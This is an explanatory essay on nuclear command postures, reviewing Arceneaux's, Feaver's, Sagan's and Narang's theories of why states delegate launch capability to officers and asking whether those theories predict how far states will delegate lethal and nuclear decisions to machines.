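# Predicting how much autonomy states will delegate to AI from their nuclear command postures

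## What a nuclear command posture is

A nuclear command posture is the set of rules, custody arrangements and locks that determine who can launch a state's nuclear weapons, and when. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. Each has had to decide how far to trust its own officers, and their decisions differ greatly. A British submarine crew on patrol has everything it needs to fire. Other states store their warheads away from their missiles, so that no single unit could launch a nuclear weapon.

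The posture is part of a larger system called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry warning and launch orders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides the American system into sensors, command posts, communication links and the nuclear forces themselves. That system has more than 250 components, which the armed services added piecemeal over decades. Much of its work is routine, such as watching foreign forces, revising war plans, training crews and keeping the weapons serviceable. Other countries' systems look quite different. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), which reports on a workshop of fifty specialists at Stanford University, found no common standards of performance among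 the national systems.

When the United States detects a missile attack, satellites pick up the heat of the launch and radars then track the missiles. Military leaders brief the president in an emergency conference. The president chooses a plan, usually one prepared long before, and confirms his or her identity with codes from a card the president always carries. The Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then pass the order to the crews. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts therefore estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

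### The always/never dilemma

Designers of a nuclear command system have to ensure that the weapons always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise. Political scientists, following Peter Feaver, call this the always/never dilemma, because steps that serve one aim often harm the other.

An enemy's first strike threatens "always." The enemy could try to destroy the weapons, but it would be easier to attempt decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their links to the forces so that nobody can order retaliation. A state that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate has what strategists call a secure second strike. Many strategists have thought this fairly easy to obtain, but Arceneaux argues in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that they overlook how fragile the command links can be. A government that doubts its links has a reason to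 fire early in a crisis, while it still can.

The "never" requirement can fail through accident or unauthorised use. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and all but one of the safety mechanisms on one bomb failed. Unauthorised use occurs when the people who hold a weapon fire it without permission. The culprit could be a rogue general, but Arceneaux also describes a commander who fires his nuclear weapons because his position is about to fall and the enemy would otherwise capture them.

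The trade-off is clearest in the choice between keeping weapons assembled and keeping them in pieces. If the warhead is already on the missile, few steps separate the order from the launch, and an enemy will find it hard to catch the force unready. But a frightened crew would also need only those few steps to cause a nuclear detonation. If the state instead keeps warheads and missiles in separate depots under different guards, no single unit can misuse a weapon, but when the order comes, somebody has to bring the parts together, which takes time and exposes the convoy to attack. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons under apartheid, kept them disassembled in peacetime, as Narang (2019) describes in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, and needed political, military and scientific representatives to assemble one.

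The choice is easier for rich states because they can buy hardened and duplicated communications. Poorer states may have to rely mostly on keeping the parts of their weapons separate, and Narang points out that they lose this protection when they most need it. Once they assemble the weapons and send them out, they may have no other way to restrain the crews.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) defines PALs as "coded switches" that supplement the administrative rules on using the weapons. Modern PALs are built into the warhead's design and allow only a limited number of tries. With a PAL, leaders can give a unit a complete weapon and withhold the means of using it until they send the code. Narang treats a PAL as a device that can delay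 use but not rule it out, since someone with enough time and skill might get round it. A PAL also does not restrain a commander who already has the code, so an observer has to ask who holds the codes as well as whether locks exist.

### Assertive, conditional and delegative control

Scholars of the Cold War divided states into those whose leaders kept control of their nuclear weapons and those whose leaders delegated it. Arceneaux and Narang both find this division too static. Soldiers, sailors and air crews have to deliver the weapons, so every state that intends to be able to use them must at some point give these forces use capability, the practical ability to launch, but states differ in when they do so.

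Arceneaux accordingly sorts postures by timing, and pairs each moment with other things that an outside observer can look for.

| | Assertive control | Conditional control | Delegative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds use capability | Political leaders | Leaders in peacetime, officers in a crisis | Officers at all times |
| Warheads and missiles | Apart, in dispersed stores | Apart in peacetime, but close enough to join quickly | Joined and ready |
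| Locks | Extensive PALs or equivalents | Some, which officers can bypass | Few or none |
| When control passes to officers | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | Already in peacetime |
| Main danger | Decapitation | Unintended escalation | Accidental or unauthorised use |

Cold War France, for example, chose delegative control deliberately. It gave its First Army short-range nuclear weapons and the capability to use them, so that the Soviet Union could not count on achieving even a limited objective without a nuclear response. The drawback is that control of the weapons then depends almost entirely on the officers' professionalism.

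Under assertive control, the weapons tend to "fail safe", meaning they stay unused if orders stop coming. In contrast, a force "fails deadly" if its crews can still fire after losing contact with their leaders. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, rates assertive control the least likely of the three to turn a crisis into a nuclear war. However, a state that adopts it may be unable to answer a first strike.

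The danger in conditional control comes from the changeover. An adversary who sees warheads moving to missile bases cannot easily tell a precaution from preparations for an attack, and may strike before the warheads are in place. In the same few days, the military gains a large say in decisions that politicians had reserved for themselves, just when everyone has the worst information.

Real arsenals don't always fit the table. One state can have two postures at once, usually because of its submarines. A missile submarine on patrol has its warheads aboard and may be out of contact, so its crew can launch unless the state withholds a code. Narang also adds a stage between early and late, for a state that would ready a weapon while losing a war, mainly to frighten a powerful ally into helping, as South Africa planned to do. Two states in the same column may have little in common. Narang notes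 that a state may delegate in peacetime because it has great confidence in its crews and procedures, or because it fears that communications will not survive the first shot.

Command postures are also hard to observe, because governments guard them closely and the crises that would reveal them are rare. Narang concedes that scholars often infer a state's command arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy. Predictions based on command postures therefore rely on data that are partly guesswork.

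### Use capability and authority

The table records who is able to launch nuclear weapons, which can differ from who has the authority to order their use. In the United States only the president has that authority, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, so authority is about as centralised as it can be. Yet Narang notes that for much of the Cold War, American submarine crews could have fired their missiles after losing all contact with Washington, and bomber crews on airborne alert had the physical means to drop their bombs.

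Leaders can also predelegate authority, giving lower commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as the loss of contact with the capital. An officer may have this permission but lack the code, or have a missile ready to fire but no permission. Arceneaux classifies postures by capability because it bears more directly on the always/never dilemma than permission does. If discipline or communications break down, what happens depends on what the people holding the weapons are able to do.

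### Delegation to machines

A state can delegate a lethal decision to an officer or to a computer. Machine delegation here means letting a machine select, approve or carry out a lethal act without a person deciding on that act. It can occur at three levels.

The highest level is the nuclear launch decision. A machine would make this decision if, for example, a computer sent the launch order based on its own sensor readings. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to get a retaliatory order through after a decapitating strike, is the best-known step in that direction. Several governments have promised that humans will make the decision, but Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to this.

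The level below it covers the warning and planning that feed the decision. Computers already do much of this work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American system assesses a possible attack using two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. This precaution follows several false warnings of nuclear attack that the United States received during the Cold War. A machine that only reports a launch has decided nothing, so this level falls short of machine delegation as long as a person weighs the report. But it is unclear how much weighing a person can do in under ten minutes. If software has classified the attack as real and drafted the possible replies, the president may have little left to do except accept one. A government could therefore keep its promise about the launch order and still hand much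 of the decision to software.

The last level is conventional weapons, where delegation to machines is an established practice. Discussions of it use three labels, distinguished by what the human does. The campaign group Human Rights Watch set them out in 2012, and *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reproduces them.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, an armed drone's software may pick out and rank vehicles on the ground while its crew decides whether to fire. With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks by itself and a person can only stop it. The common example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, it finds and shoots at them while the crew supervises, because there may be no time to get permission. With a human *out* of the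 loop, a person has no part in the individual attack. Some loitering munitions, for example, circle over an area until they detect a target of the right type, such as an enemy radar, and then dive into it.

Even in that last case, people set limits beforehand on the area, the time in the air and the category of target. The labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself, since the crew of an air defence system can often switch between modes. A supervisor who has two seconds to press a stop button is nominally on the loop but can't meaningfully supervise the weapon.

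In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen, then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted 154 military systems with some automated targeting. In 50 of them the software only advised a human operator, while 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Public records did not show which group another 31 belonged to, and nearly all the rest were unarmed. The count is dated, but it shows where militaries first accepted attacks without direct human involvement. Most of the 49 systems defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, where a human decision would come too late.

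Nuclear-armed states have long had to decide how far to trust their own officers with the ability to launch. Outside threats, fear of domestic rivals, and relations between politicians and soldiers help explain their decisions. Do the same factors predict which of these states will let machines make lethal decisions, in nuclear command and in conventional war?

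## Why states adopt different command postures

When the Cold War ended, political scientists expected more countries to build nuclear weapons, but disagreed about how safely they would keep them. Optimists thought new nuclear powers would manage at least as well as the superpowers had. Pessimists answered that the superpowers' own record was hardly reassuring and that poorer, less stable states would do worse, as Arceneaux and Feaver recall in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). Neither side could say which states would control their weapons tightly and which would hand them to officers. Predicting this requires a theory of why states adopt different command postures. For a long time, scholars had to build such theories almost entirely from American experience, because so little was public about other states.

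### Trust, time pressure and military interests

Feaver's 1992/93 article "Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations" offered an early answer. In Arceneaux's summary, how much leaders delegate depends on two conditions, one of which is the stability of relations between politicians and soldiers. Leaders whose officers reliably obey them can hand over the weapons with little risk, which makes the force harder for an enemy to disarm. Leaders who are afraid of their officers will keep the weapons from them, because holding the weapons would also strengthen the officers in a domestic power struggle.

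The other condition is what Feaver called time-urgency, meaning how quickly a state believes it must be able to use its arsenal. A state with few weapons, little territory to hide them in and a nuclear-armed enemy next door could lose its whole arsenal in one surprise attack. Its leaders therefore have a reason to let crews fire without waiting for orders from a capital that may already have been destroyed.

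These conditions can favour opposite postures. Pakistan has a small arsenal and a nuclear-armed neighbour, which favours delegation, but also a history of coups, which favours central control. Narang raised this problem in a 2014 book, *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*. In a 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux asked which posture a state adopts when its security predicts one and its relations with its soldiers predict another.

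Scott Sagan, the political scientist who edited the 2022 volume with Narang, examined the military's preferences in "The Origins of Military Doctrine and Command and Control Systems" (2000). Armed forces are large organisations that want bigger budgets, freedom to run their internal affairs, and command over operations once fighting starts. They rely on fixed routines to cope with uncertainty, and they tend to think harder about the battle than about its political purpose. They favour offensive plans, which need more troops and supplies and are easier for the services to coordinate in advance. With nuclear weapons, the same preferences lead officers to seek delegative control, which gives them custody of the weapons and a standard procedure to train for, and makes them less dependent on distant politicians in a crisis.

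Feaver and Sagan therefore make different predictions about a country whose officers are obedient but have no say in policy. Feaver's reasoning implies that its politicians can safely delegate, while Sagan's implies that nobody with influence is pressing them to. India is such a country, and its posture is assertive, which fits Sagan's prediction better.

### Strategy and the moment of delegation

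Narang argues that every state must hand over use capability at some point, and that the timing depends on what the state wants its weapons to do.

Some states threaten to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, a strategy Narang calls asymmetric escalation. They have to delegate early in a crisis, because the weapons must still be usable after the invader has begun cutting communications. States that want only to answer a nuclear attack, a strategy of assured retaliation, can wait much longer. Their reply has to be certain but not quick, so their leaders can keep control even until after the first nuclear weapon has landed. States with a catalytic strategy, which aims to draw in a powerful ally, as South Africa's did, fall in between. They would hold off while they had a chance of winning alone, but not so long that help would arrive too late.

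A state's command posture also depends on how much it trusts its communications. Confident peacetime delegators such as Britain need an excellent NC3 system, and Narang points out that very late delegators do too. China, for example, has to trust that an order will get through after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts neither its procedures nor its communications is likely to keep its weapons locked away in peacetime and hand them over to the military as soon as a crisis begins.

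Explaining command posture by nuclear strategy has two problems, though. Narang's 2014 book treats command arrangements as one component of a state's nuclear strategy, so a match between the two is weak evidence that one explains the other. Arceneaux also suspects that the same causes produce both the strategy and the command posture.

### The decision tree

Arceneaux's theory of why states adopt different command postures covers regional nuclear powers, meaning every state that has built its own arsenal apart from the United States and the Soviet Union. The eight regional powers are Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which dismantled its weapons between 1989 and 1991. Arceneaux leaves out the superpowers because they had almost unlimited money for their arsenals, promised to defend distant allies with them, and worried above all about a sudden,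 massive nuclear strike. The theory therefore yields no prediction for the United States or Russia.

To determine which pressure prevails, Arceneaux asks three questions in a fixed order, and the answers to the earlier ones can make the last irrelevant.

The first factor is whether a state faces a nearby enemy that has a decisive conventional advantage, in numbers or quality, and a short route over ground that favours an attacker. A weaker state behind mountains or a wide stretch of water may hold out with conventional forces, but without such a barrier it could lose very quickly, and nuclear weapons may be its only way to make up the difference. An exposed state therefore benefits from lowering the nuclear threshold, the point in a conflict at which it would use nuclear weapons, as Cold War France did by arming its First Army with them. Arceneaux holds that assertive control is too risky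 for a state in this position, whatever its domestic politics.

Threats to the regime from inside the country, such as coups, armed rebellions and mass protests, push leaders to keep nuclear weapons under their own control. This denies rivals the resources and standing that come with the weapons. The weapons also symbolize a leader's power, and Arceneaux cites Mao Zedong's fear that losing control of China's weapons to competitors would undermine his authority at home. In some countries, the people who threaten the regime are also the most likely to seize a weapon.

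A state that needs to guard against rivals and thieves and also deter an invader has to compromise. Conditional control lets it do the first in peacetime and the second in a crisis.

The last question applies only to states with neither problem. It is how much organisational autonomy the military has, meaning how far the armed forces run their own appointments, plans and operations. Where the military has long had this autonomy, Arceneaux expects politicians to rely on its professionalism in nuclear matters too, and to grant the delegative control that officers want for the reasons Sagan gave. Arceneaux expects politicians who are used to shutting officers out to exclude them from nuclear planning as well. To avoid circular reasoning, Arceneaux judges military organisational autonomy from conventional matters only: who picks senior commanders, who decides on weapons upgrades, deployments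 and doctrine, and whether officers have a formal role in advising on policy.

| Situation | Predicted posture | Reason | Cases in the dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enemy nearby, secure regime | Delegative | Leaders can plan for the invader alone and want a low nuclear threshold | France, 1960–1991 |
| Strong enemy nearby, regime under threat | Conditional | Central control guards against rivals in peacetime, and early release deters the invader | Pakistan, North Korea |
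| No such enemy, regime under threat | Assertive | Rivals at home are the main danger | South Africa |
| Neither threat, high military organisational autonomy | Delegative | Politicians trust the officers, who want custody | Britain, France since 1991, Israel |
| Neither threat, low military organisational autonomy | Assertive | Politicians already exclude officers from planning | India, China |

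### France before and after 1991

France appears twice in the table because its circumstances changed but its posture apparently did not. During the Cold War, the Tactical Air Force had nuclear weapons for its aircraft, and the First Army had short-range nuclear missiles called Pluton. French leaders intended to use both for a last warning, a limited nuclear strike on the advancing army to show Moscow that a full nuclear exchange would come next.

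According to Arceneaux and Feaver, the president had a code that confirmed an order was genuine, but crews could apparently fire without waiting for it. It is unclear whether the short-range weapons also had locks.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, France withdrew its Pluton missiles and cancelled their replacement. It kept its submarines on constant patrol, and Arceneaux argues that their crews can still launch without political approval. Because France no longer faces a threat of invasion, the last step of the tree now explains this delegation by the French military's high organisational autonomy.

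This explanation is neat, but it is hard to tell apart from habit, and the facts are disputed. Some scholars believe that French submarine crews need a code from political leaders before they can launch. If they are right, the explanation may have wrongly predicted France's posture since 1991.

### How well the tree fits

Arceneaux's dissertation examines India, Pakistan and South Africa in detail. The later paper, *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, replaces South Africa with Britain, which gives it one example of each posture. Arceneaux interviewed dozens of political and military insiders for the Indian, Pakistani and South African cases, and used published histories and official documents for the British one. The interviews matter because a posture that matches the theory's prediction is weak evidence unless an investigator can also show that leaders chose it for the reasons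 the theory gives.

South Africa is a useful case because the theories make different predictions about it. It had no stronger neighbour. Its armed forces had great political influence, so on Sagan's account they should have obtained custody of the weapons. But the apartheid government feared for its survival at home, and its controls were extremely tight. Each bomb was stored as two halves in separate vaults. To have one assembled, the president had to send simultaneous orders to the ministers of defence and energy, who then passed authentication codes down parallel chains through the military, the atomic energy corporation and the state arms company. A mechanical lock also blocked the uranium projectile that would set off the reaction. Drawing on interviews and archival documents, Arceneaux traces these arrangements to fear for the regime, which supports placing domestic threats ahead of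 military interests in the tree.

Judged only by its outcomes, the tree does well. Arceneaux reports that it predicts nine cases out of ten correctly, or eight out of nine without North Korea, about which outsiders know very little. There are only eight regional nuclear powers, so some must count more than once, as France does in the dissertation. The dissertation's tally, which omits North Korea, was seven out of eight, and Arceneaux identifies Israel as the one it got wrong.

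Arceneaux judges that Israel has faced no enemy stronger than itself since it acquired nuclear weapons in 1967. Its regime is stable, and its armed forces have long had close ties to political leaders. The decision tree therefore predicts delegative control. However, the little evidence available points to assertive control, with civilians excluding the military from nuclear decisions from the beginning. Arceneaux does not explain this mismatch. Although it is only one miss in ten, it matters because it casts doubt on the tree's last step, which assumes that politicians who trust soldiers with conventional war will also trust them with nuclear weapons.

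### Three rival explanations

Arceneaux checked three other explanations against the same evidence, and Feaver's stability hypothesis did worst. It predicts that states with stable civil-military relations will delegate and states with unstable ones will keep assertive control. South Asia should be an easy test, because India and Pakistan are at opposite extremes. India's officers have never challenged civilian supremacy, yet India's posture is assertive. Pakistan's armed forces have taken power four times, yet Pakistan plans to hand over use capability early in a crisis. Arceneaux reasons that if a hypothesis fails where its supposed cause is strongest, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. South Africa is another failure in the dissertation, because it had an assertive posture despite stable relations between politicians and soldiers.

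The verdict on Pakistan is a little harsh. Pakistan's peacetime arrangements are about as centralised as Feaver would expect. His reasoning also assumes that civilians keep weapons away from soldiers, but in Pakistan the army runs the arsenal.

Arsenal vulnerability, the idea behind time-urgency, explains little either. India borders two nuclear-armed states that could strike its forces quickly, yet it kept its posture assertive even in the early years, when its command system was highly vulnerable. Pakistan does plan to release its weapons early, but its officials attribute this to India's conventional strength, not to fear of a nuclear first strike. Cold War Britain offers less support than the size of its arsenal suggests (about 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 45,000 or so in the late 1980s). Arceneaux notes that British leaders had delegated before they came to fear that a Soviet strike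 could destroy their forces. They went on delegating after the Soviet Union collapsed.

This finding holds only for regional powers. Arceneaux and Feaver accept that nuclear threats strongly shaped the American and Soviet systems, so the finding does not refute the argument that insecure forces push a state towards automation.

Arceneaux treats nuclear strategy as the most serious rival explanation. By this explanation, states should need to delegate only if they plan to use nuclear weapons early in a war. India, China and South Africa fit this pattern. Britain doesn't, because it plans for late use, as India does, but delegates in peacetime. Pakistan plans to use nuclear weapons first if it must, but keeps them under central control until a crisis begins.

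These objections succeed against a version of the argument in which states either delegate or don't, but they are much weaker against the scale Narang proposed in 2019. That scale puts Pakistan exactly where Arceneaux does, and it explains Britain's posture by the country's confidence in its crews and procedures. It also better fits Israel, which Narang places among the states that would release weapons in the middle of a war, if at all. But outsiders can hardly measure a government's confidence in its own procedures, so an analyst can always invoke it to explain an exception.

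### What Arceneaux and Feaver concluded together

In their 2022 chapter, Arceneaux and Feaver examined all eight regional powers and drew more cautious conclusions than Arceneaux had on his own. They compared nuclear threats, conventional threats, nuclear strategy, domestic instability, and the influence of the armed forces as explanations for these states' command postures, and found that each had a mixed record. Feaver thus agreed that nuclear threats, which underlie his own concept of time-urgency, are at best a weak explanation for these states.

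Arceneaux and Feaver also do not claim to have settled which pressure prevails when two conflict, the problem Arceneaux had built the tree to solve. They call for more research into when each factor matters and suggest studying Pakistan and North Korea.

Conventional threats were the best explanation. Every regional power that has faced a severe one (Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea) adopted delegative or conditional control. But conventional threats cannot explain why Britain and France kept delegating after the danger had passed. Arceneaux and Feaver attribute this to bureaucratic inertia. Military organisations tend to keep the arrangements they started with, and Britain's armed forces successfully resisted PALs. If inertia is this strong, an analyst who looks only at a state's present circumstances may misread its posture, because the causes may lie in the 1950s.

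### Reasons for caution

Explanations of command postures depend a good deal on how one classifies each state. In the dissertation, Arceneaux holds that the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao launched in 1966, did not directly threaten China's regime, and so attributes China's assertive posture to the low organisational autonomy of its military. The joint chapter treats the same upheaval as domestic instability that tightened control. The predicted posture is the same, but the reason differs. Arceneaux, writing alone, also lists Pakistan as a case that arsenal vulnerability fails to explain, while the joint chapter lists it as a fit.

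The prediction for France depends on whether its regime is classified as secure. In 1961, during the Algerian War, France had a coup attempt that, according to Arceneaux and Feaver, "directly impinged on the nuclear arsenal". A strong enemy and a threatened regime should lead to conditional control, at least for some years. Arceneaux predicts delegative control for the whole period from 1960, which follows only if the regime counts as secure throughout.

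The postures are also open to argument. Narang suspects that India, like Pakistan, may early in a conflict give its forces the ability to use nuclear weapons, and that its submarine crews may have that ability as soon as they put to sea. If so, one of the detailed cases would count as a wrong prediction. For North Korea, Arceneaux infers the early release of weapons largely from the country's stated readiness to strike first, and then counts the case as a correct prediction. Eight out of nine is therefore the fairer score to quote.

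A more basic problem is that Arceneaux knew most of the postures before drawing the tree. The tree has five end points for ten cases, which leaves a lot of room to fit it to the known answers. In the dissertation, two of those end points cover only one case each, Cold War France and South Africa. Someone who knew the answers could write a shorter rule that fits better, for example that NATO members choose delegative control, other states with a strong enemy nearby choose conditional control, and all other states choose assertive control. This rule gets every case in the dissertation's table right, including Israel, but it would be rash to trust it to predict a ninth country's posture.

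Evidence about motives separates Arceneaux's tree from a rule like that. This evidence is fairly rich for India, Pakistan and South Africa but thin for China, Israel and North Korea. Arceneaux concedes that further work must show whether states adopted their postures for the reasons the theory gives or whether the matches are incidental. A forecast recorded before the facts came out would be a stricter test, and the North Korean case comes closest to one. When Arceneaux predicted conditional control there, outsiders knew almost nothing about who could launch the country's weapons, so later disclosures could still prove the prediction wrong.

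## How a command posture might predict trust in machines

Theories of command posture are about officers, so using them to forecast what a state will do with machines requires an assumption about how its leaders see machines. Leaders might see a machine as another subordinate and trust it about as much as they trust the others. They might see it as a way to manage with fewer subordinates, or as a backup in case nobody in the capital is left to give an order. A state that distrusts its officers should be slow to automate if its leaders see machines as subordinates, but quick if they see them as replacements. Leaders may also never connect their trust in officers with their trust in machines, in which case command posture would not help predict what the state does with machines.

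### Carry-over: machines are trusted where officers are

According to the carry-over hypothesis, a state that lets its officers fire without asking permission will let machines do so too. A government that has had submarine crews able to launch on their own for decades is used to letting people far from the capital make lethal decisions. It probably also has safeguards that make this tolerable, such as careful selection of crews, realistic exercises, honest reporting of mistakes and written limits on what a unit may do alone. Engineers need similar safeguards to test an automated weapon and to limit where, when and at what it may fire. By the same reasoning, a government that won't give its own generals custody of warheads is unlikely to let a contractor's software decide when to fire.

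The hypothesis fits the United States best, but only for conventional weapons. The country trusted its Cold War submarine crews with the ability to launch nuclear weapons, and it lets the Phalanx gun on its warships fire by itself. The hypothesis fits poorly in nuclear command, because the United States promises that humans will control any use of nuclear weapons. Britain, which also trusts its submarine crews, makes the same promise.

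Sagan's account of what officers want may explain why trust would carry over in one field and not the other. Officers who want custody of nuclear weapons gain nothing from a machine that takes it away. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of the planned B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop". An automatic bomber makes its pilots redundant, but an automatic gun that protects a ship from missiles leaves the captain as much in charge as before. If this is right, an influential military will welcome machines that serve its officers and resist those that replace them.

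### Substitution: machines replace distrusted officers

The substitution hypothesis predicts the opposite relation, with machines becoming more attractive to rulers the less they trust their soldiers. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, suggested that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could control them, and that this could appeal especially to a regime afraid of a coup. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, develops the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He starts from coup-proofing, the precautions that autocrats take against their own armies. Autocrats often promote commanders for loyalty instead of skill, and many set up several armed organisations so that each keeps the others in check.

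Regimes that distrust their own soldiers can also protect themselves by using machines. To use a fighter squadron, a regime has to give armed aircraft to pilots who could turn them against it. If the aircraft are remotely piloted or run by AI, a handful of loyalists in a command post can operate a much larger force, and the regime only has to watch the command post. Horowitz grants that autocrats may be wary at first, because handing decisions to a machine looks like a loss of control, but he expects their distrust of people to outweigh this. In nuclear forces, machines would reduce the chance that soldiers who secretly oppose the regime refuse to launch, and would leave fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. Horowitz concludes that autocrats may accept more risk than democracies in using AI in their nuclear forces.

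China is probably the best fit. Its leaders keep nuclear weapons away from officers in peacetime, and Mao worried about rivals getting hold of them. Horowitz also notes that Leninist regimes such as China's tend not to divide their forces into competing organisations. China's leaders would therefore give up less protection than other autocrats, who rely more on rival armies, if they ran everything from one command post. However, in November 2024 China joined the United States in affirming that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

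However, a ruler can replace soldiers and officers with machines without delegating the decision to attack. A ruler who commands a thousand drones through six loyal operators still makes that decision, as does one whose launch order goes straight to the missiles with no officer on the way. Distrust of officers gives a ruler a reason to automate the carrying out of orders. It becomes a reason to automate the decision only if the ruler expects to be dead or cut off when the decision is due. So for nuclear launch, substitution seems to depend partly on the fear of decapitation.

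Automation still requires trusted people. Someone has to write and maintain the software, and the loyalists at the command post end up with more power than any squadron commander had. A ruler familiar with history might therefore prefer a large army divided by rivalries.

Regime type alone does not seem to predict how much states want autonomous weapons either. Democracies have a reason to want them, since voters punish governments for casualties. Horowitz observes that the United States, Britain and Israel regularly describe trained people as the key to their military success. This might suggest that democracies have less use for machines, but what a ministry says about its people is weak evidence of what it buys. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution that encouraged further work towards rules for autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly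 Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, four nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States and Israel, which have elected governments, and Russia and North Korea. China, an autocracy, abstained.

### Vulnerability: insecure forces drive automation

Horowitz and colleagues proposed the vulnerability hypothesis in 2019. Automated systems are often brittle: they work well in the conditions their designers foresaw and badly in others. A state that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike may accept the risk of such failures in its nuclear forces, while a state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to.

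Horowitz argues in a 2026 article that a state's confidence in its second strike will be the main influence on how it uses AI in the nuclear field, with more confident states less likely to automate in dangerous ways. For an insecure state, software might recognise an incoming attack sooner. Uncrewed bombers or submarines with nuclear weapons could stay out for months, and an enemy would struggle to catch them all. An automatic trigger would still work after the leaders were dead. Horowitz expects states that see themselves as highly vulnerable, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", to be more tempted than others. How much a state depends on nuclear weapons also matters. Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers could follow from its belief that it is weaker than the United States in conventional war.

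North Korea fits the vulnerability explanation best, but it is also a dictatorship with good reason to distrust its generals, so the substitution explanation fits it too. Pakistan would be a cleaner test because its army runs the arsenal, and the officers who would decide whether to automate have less reason to want officers replaced. If Pakistan automated its nuclear forces heavily, vulnerability would be a better explanation than distrust.

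The vulnerability hypothesis fits poorly with Arceneaux's findings about officers. If fear of losing the arsenal makes leaders give up control, vulnerable regional powers should have delegated it to officers before AI was an option, but they mostly didn't. India, for example, did not delegate even when its command system was highly vulnerable. Nuclear threats did shape the American and Soviet systems, but that exception doesn't cover Horowitz's two examples of states tempted to delegate to AI, because both are regional powers.

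One could reconcile the findings by pointing out that an insecure government can build more missiles, hide them better, duplicate its communications, delegate to officers or delegate to machines. India's rejection of delegation to officers shows little about the other options. A government that rejected officers because it feared their political ambitions might even accept machines, which have none. On that account, though, vulnerability leads to automation only where leaders also distrust their officers, which is a narrower claim than Horowitz's.

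Another possibility is that Horowitz and Arceneaux mean different things by vulnerability. Horowitz writes about how secure leaders feel, and leaders who feel secure won't react to a weakness that outside analysts can see. This could save the hypothesis, but outsiders can hardly measure how secure leaders feel, just as they can hardly measure the confidence in procedures that Narang appeals to.

Conventional weakness may be a better predictor of automation. Arceneaux and Feaver found that it best explained delegation to officers, and Horowitz already relies on it for Russia. If fear of losing a conventional war drives automation, North Korea and Pakistan remain likely to automate, but India does not.

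The spread of AI could itself make states feel less secure. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might let an enemy follow mobile missile launchers or submarines, which both secure and insecure states rely on to survive a first strike. Horowitz doubts that this will be possible soon. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, across what may be a very large country, and hit them before they moved. It would need quiet vehicles with long endurance and a huge number of sensors to follow submarines. But under this hypothesis, a government that believed its submarines could be tracked would move towards automation even if it was wrong.

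Horowitz's forecast is about *dangerous* automation, and analysts may disagree about what counts as dangerous. Software that detects a missile launch earlier might give leaders more time to think, so even a very secure state might sensibly adopt it. Unless analysts define "dangerous" beforehand, they can call any automation prudent in a secure state and reckless in an insecure one, and no evidence could refute the hypothesis. Horowitz's examples suggest a usable list: early warning with no watch officer, nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, and launch systems that need no person to trigger them.

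### Would any government let a machine launch?

This may seem far-fetched for nuclear launch, and Horowitz gives most of the reasons. Militaries test their weapons strictly to make sure they work, but nobody can test an attack-detection algorithm on a real nuclear attack. Its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and it might then fail in a situation they had not imagined. An enemy could also hack it or feed it false data. Leaders want to be able to wait, or to stop a war from escalating, and an automatic trigger takes that choice away when they would value it most. A person can also notice that a warning makes no sense. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a malfunction and reported it as one. For such reasons, Horowitz thinks even militaries that fear decapitation are less likely to fully automate their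 early warning than theory suggests.

The Soviet Union went a long way towards automating nuclear launch. By most accounts, its Perimeter system could pass on launch authority after an attack if the General Staff did not answer. Russia has also developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, and Horowitz calls the Russian case "admittedly a large caveat".

The sceptical argument also rests on what militaries prefer, but political leaders decide who or what may launch. Horowitz mentions in a footnote that cautious soldiers and eager governments may come into conflict over AI. A ruler who fears the army is the least likely to take its advice on this. An automatic trigger also doesn't need modern AI. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations, but pointed out that states had used rule-based automation there for decades. A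 trigger could follow a few fixed rules about seismic shocks and dead telephone lines. Its designers couldn't test those rules in a real attack either, but they could read them and know how the trigger would respond.

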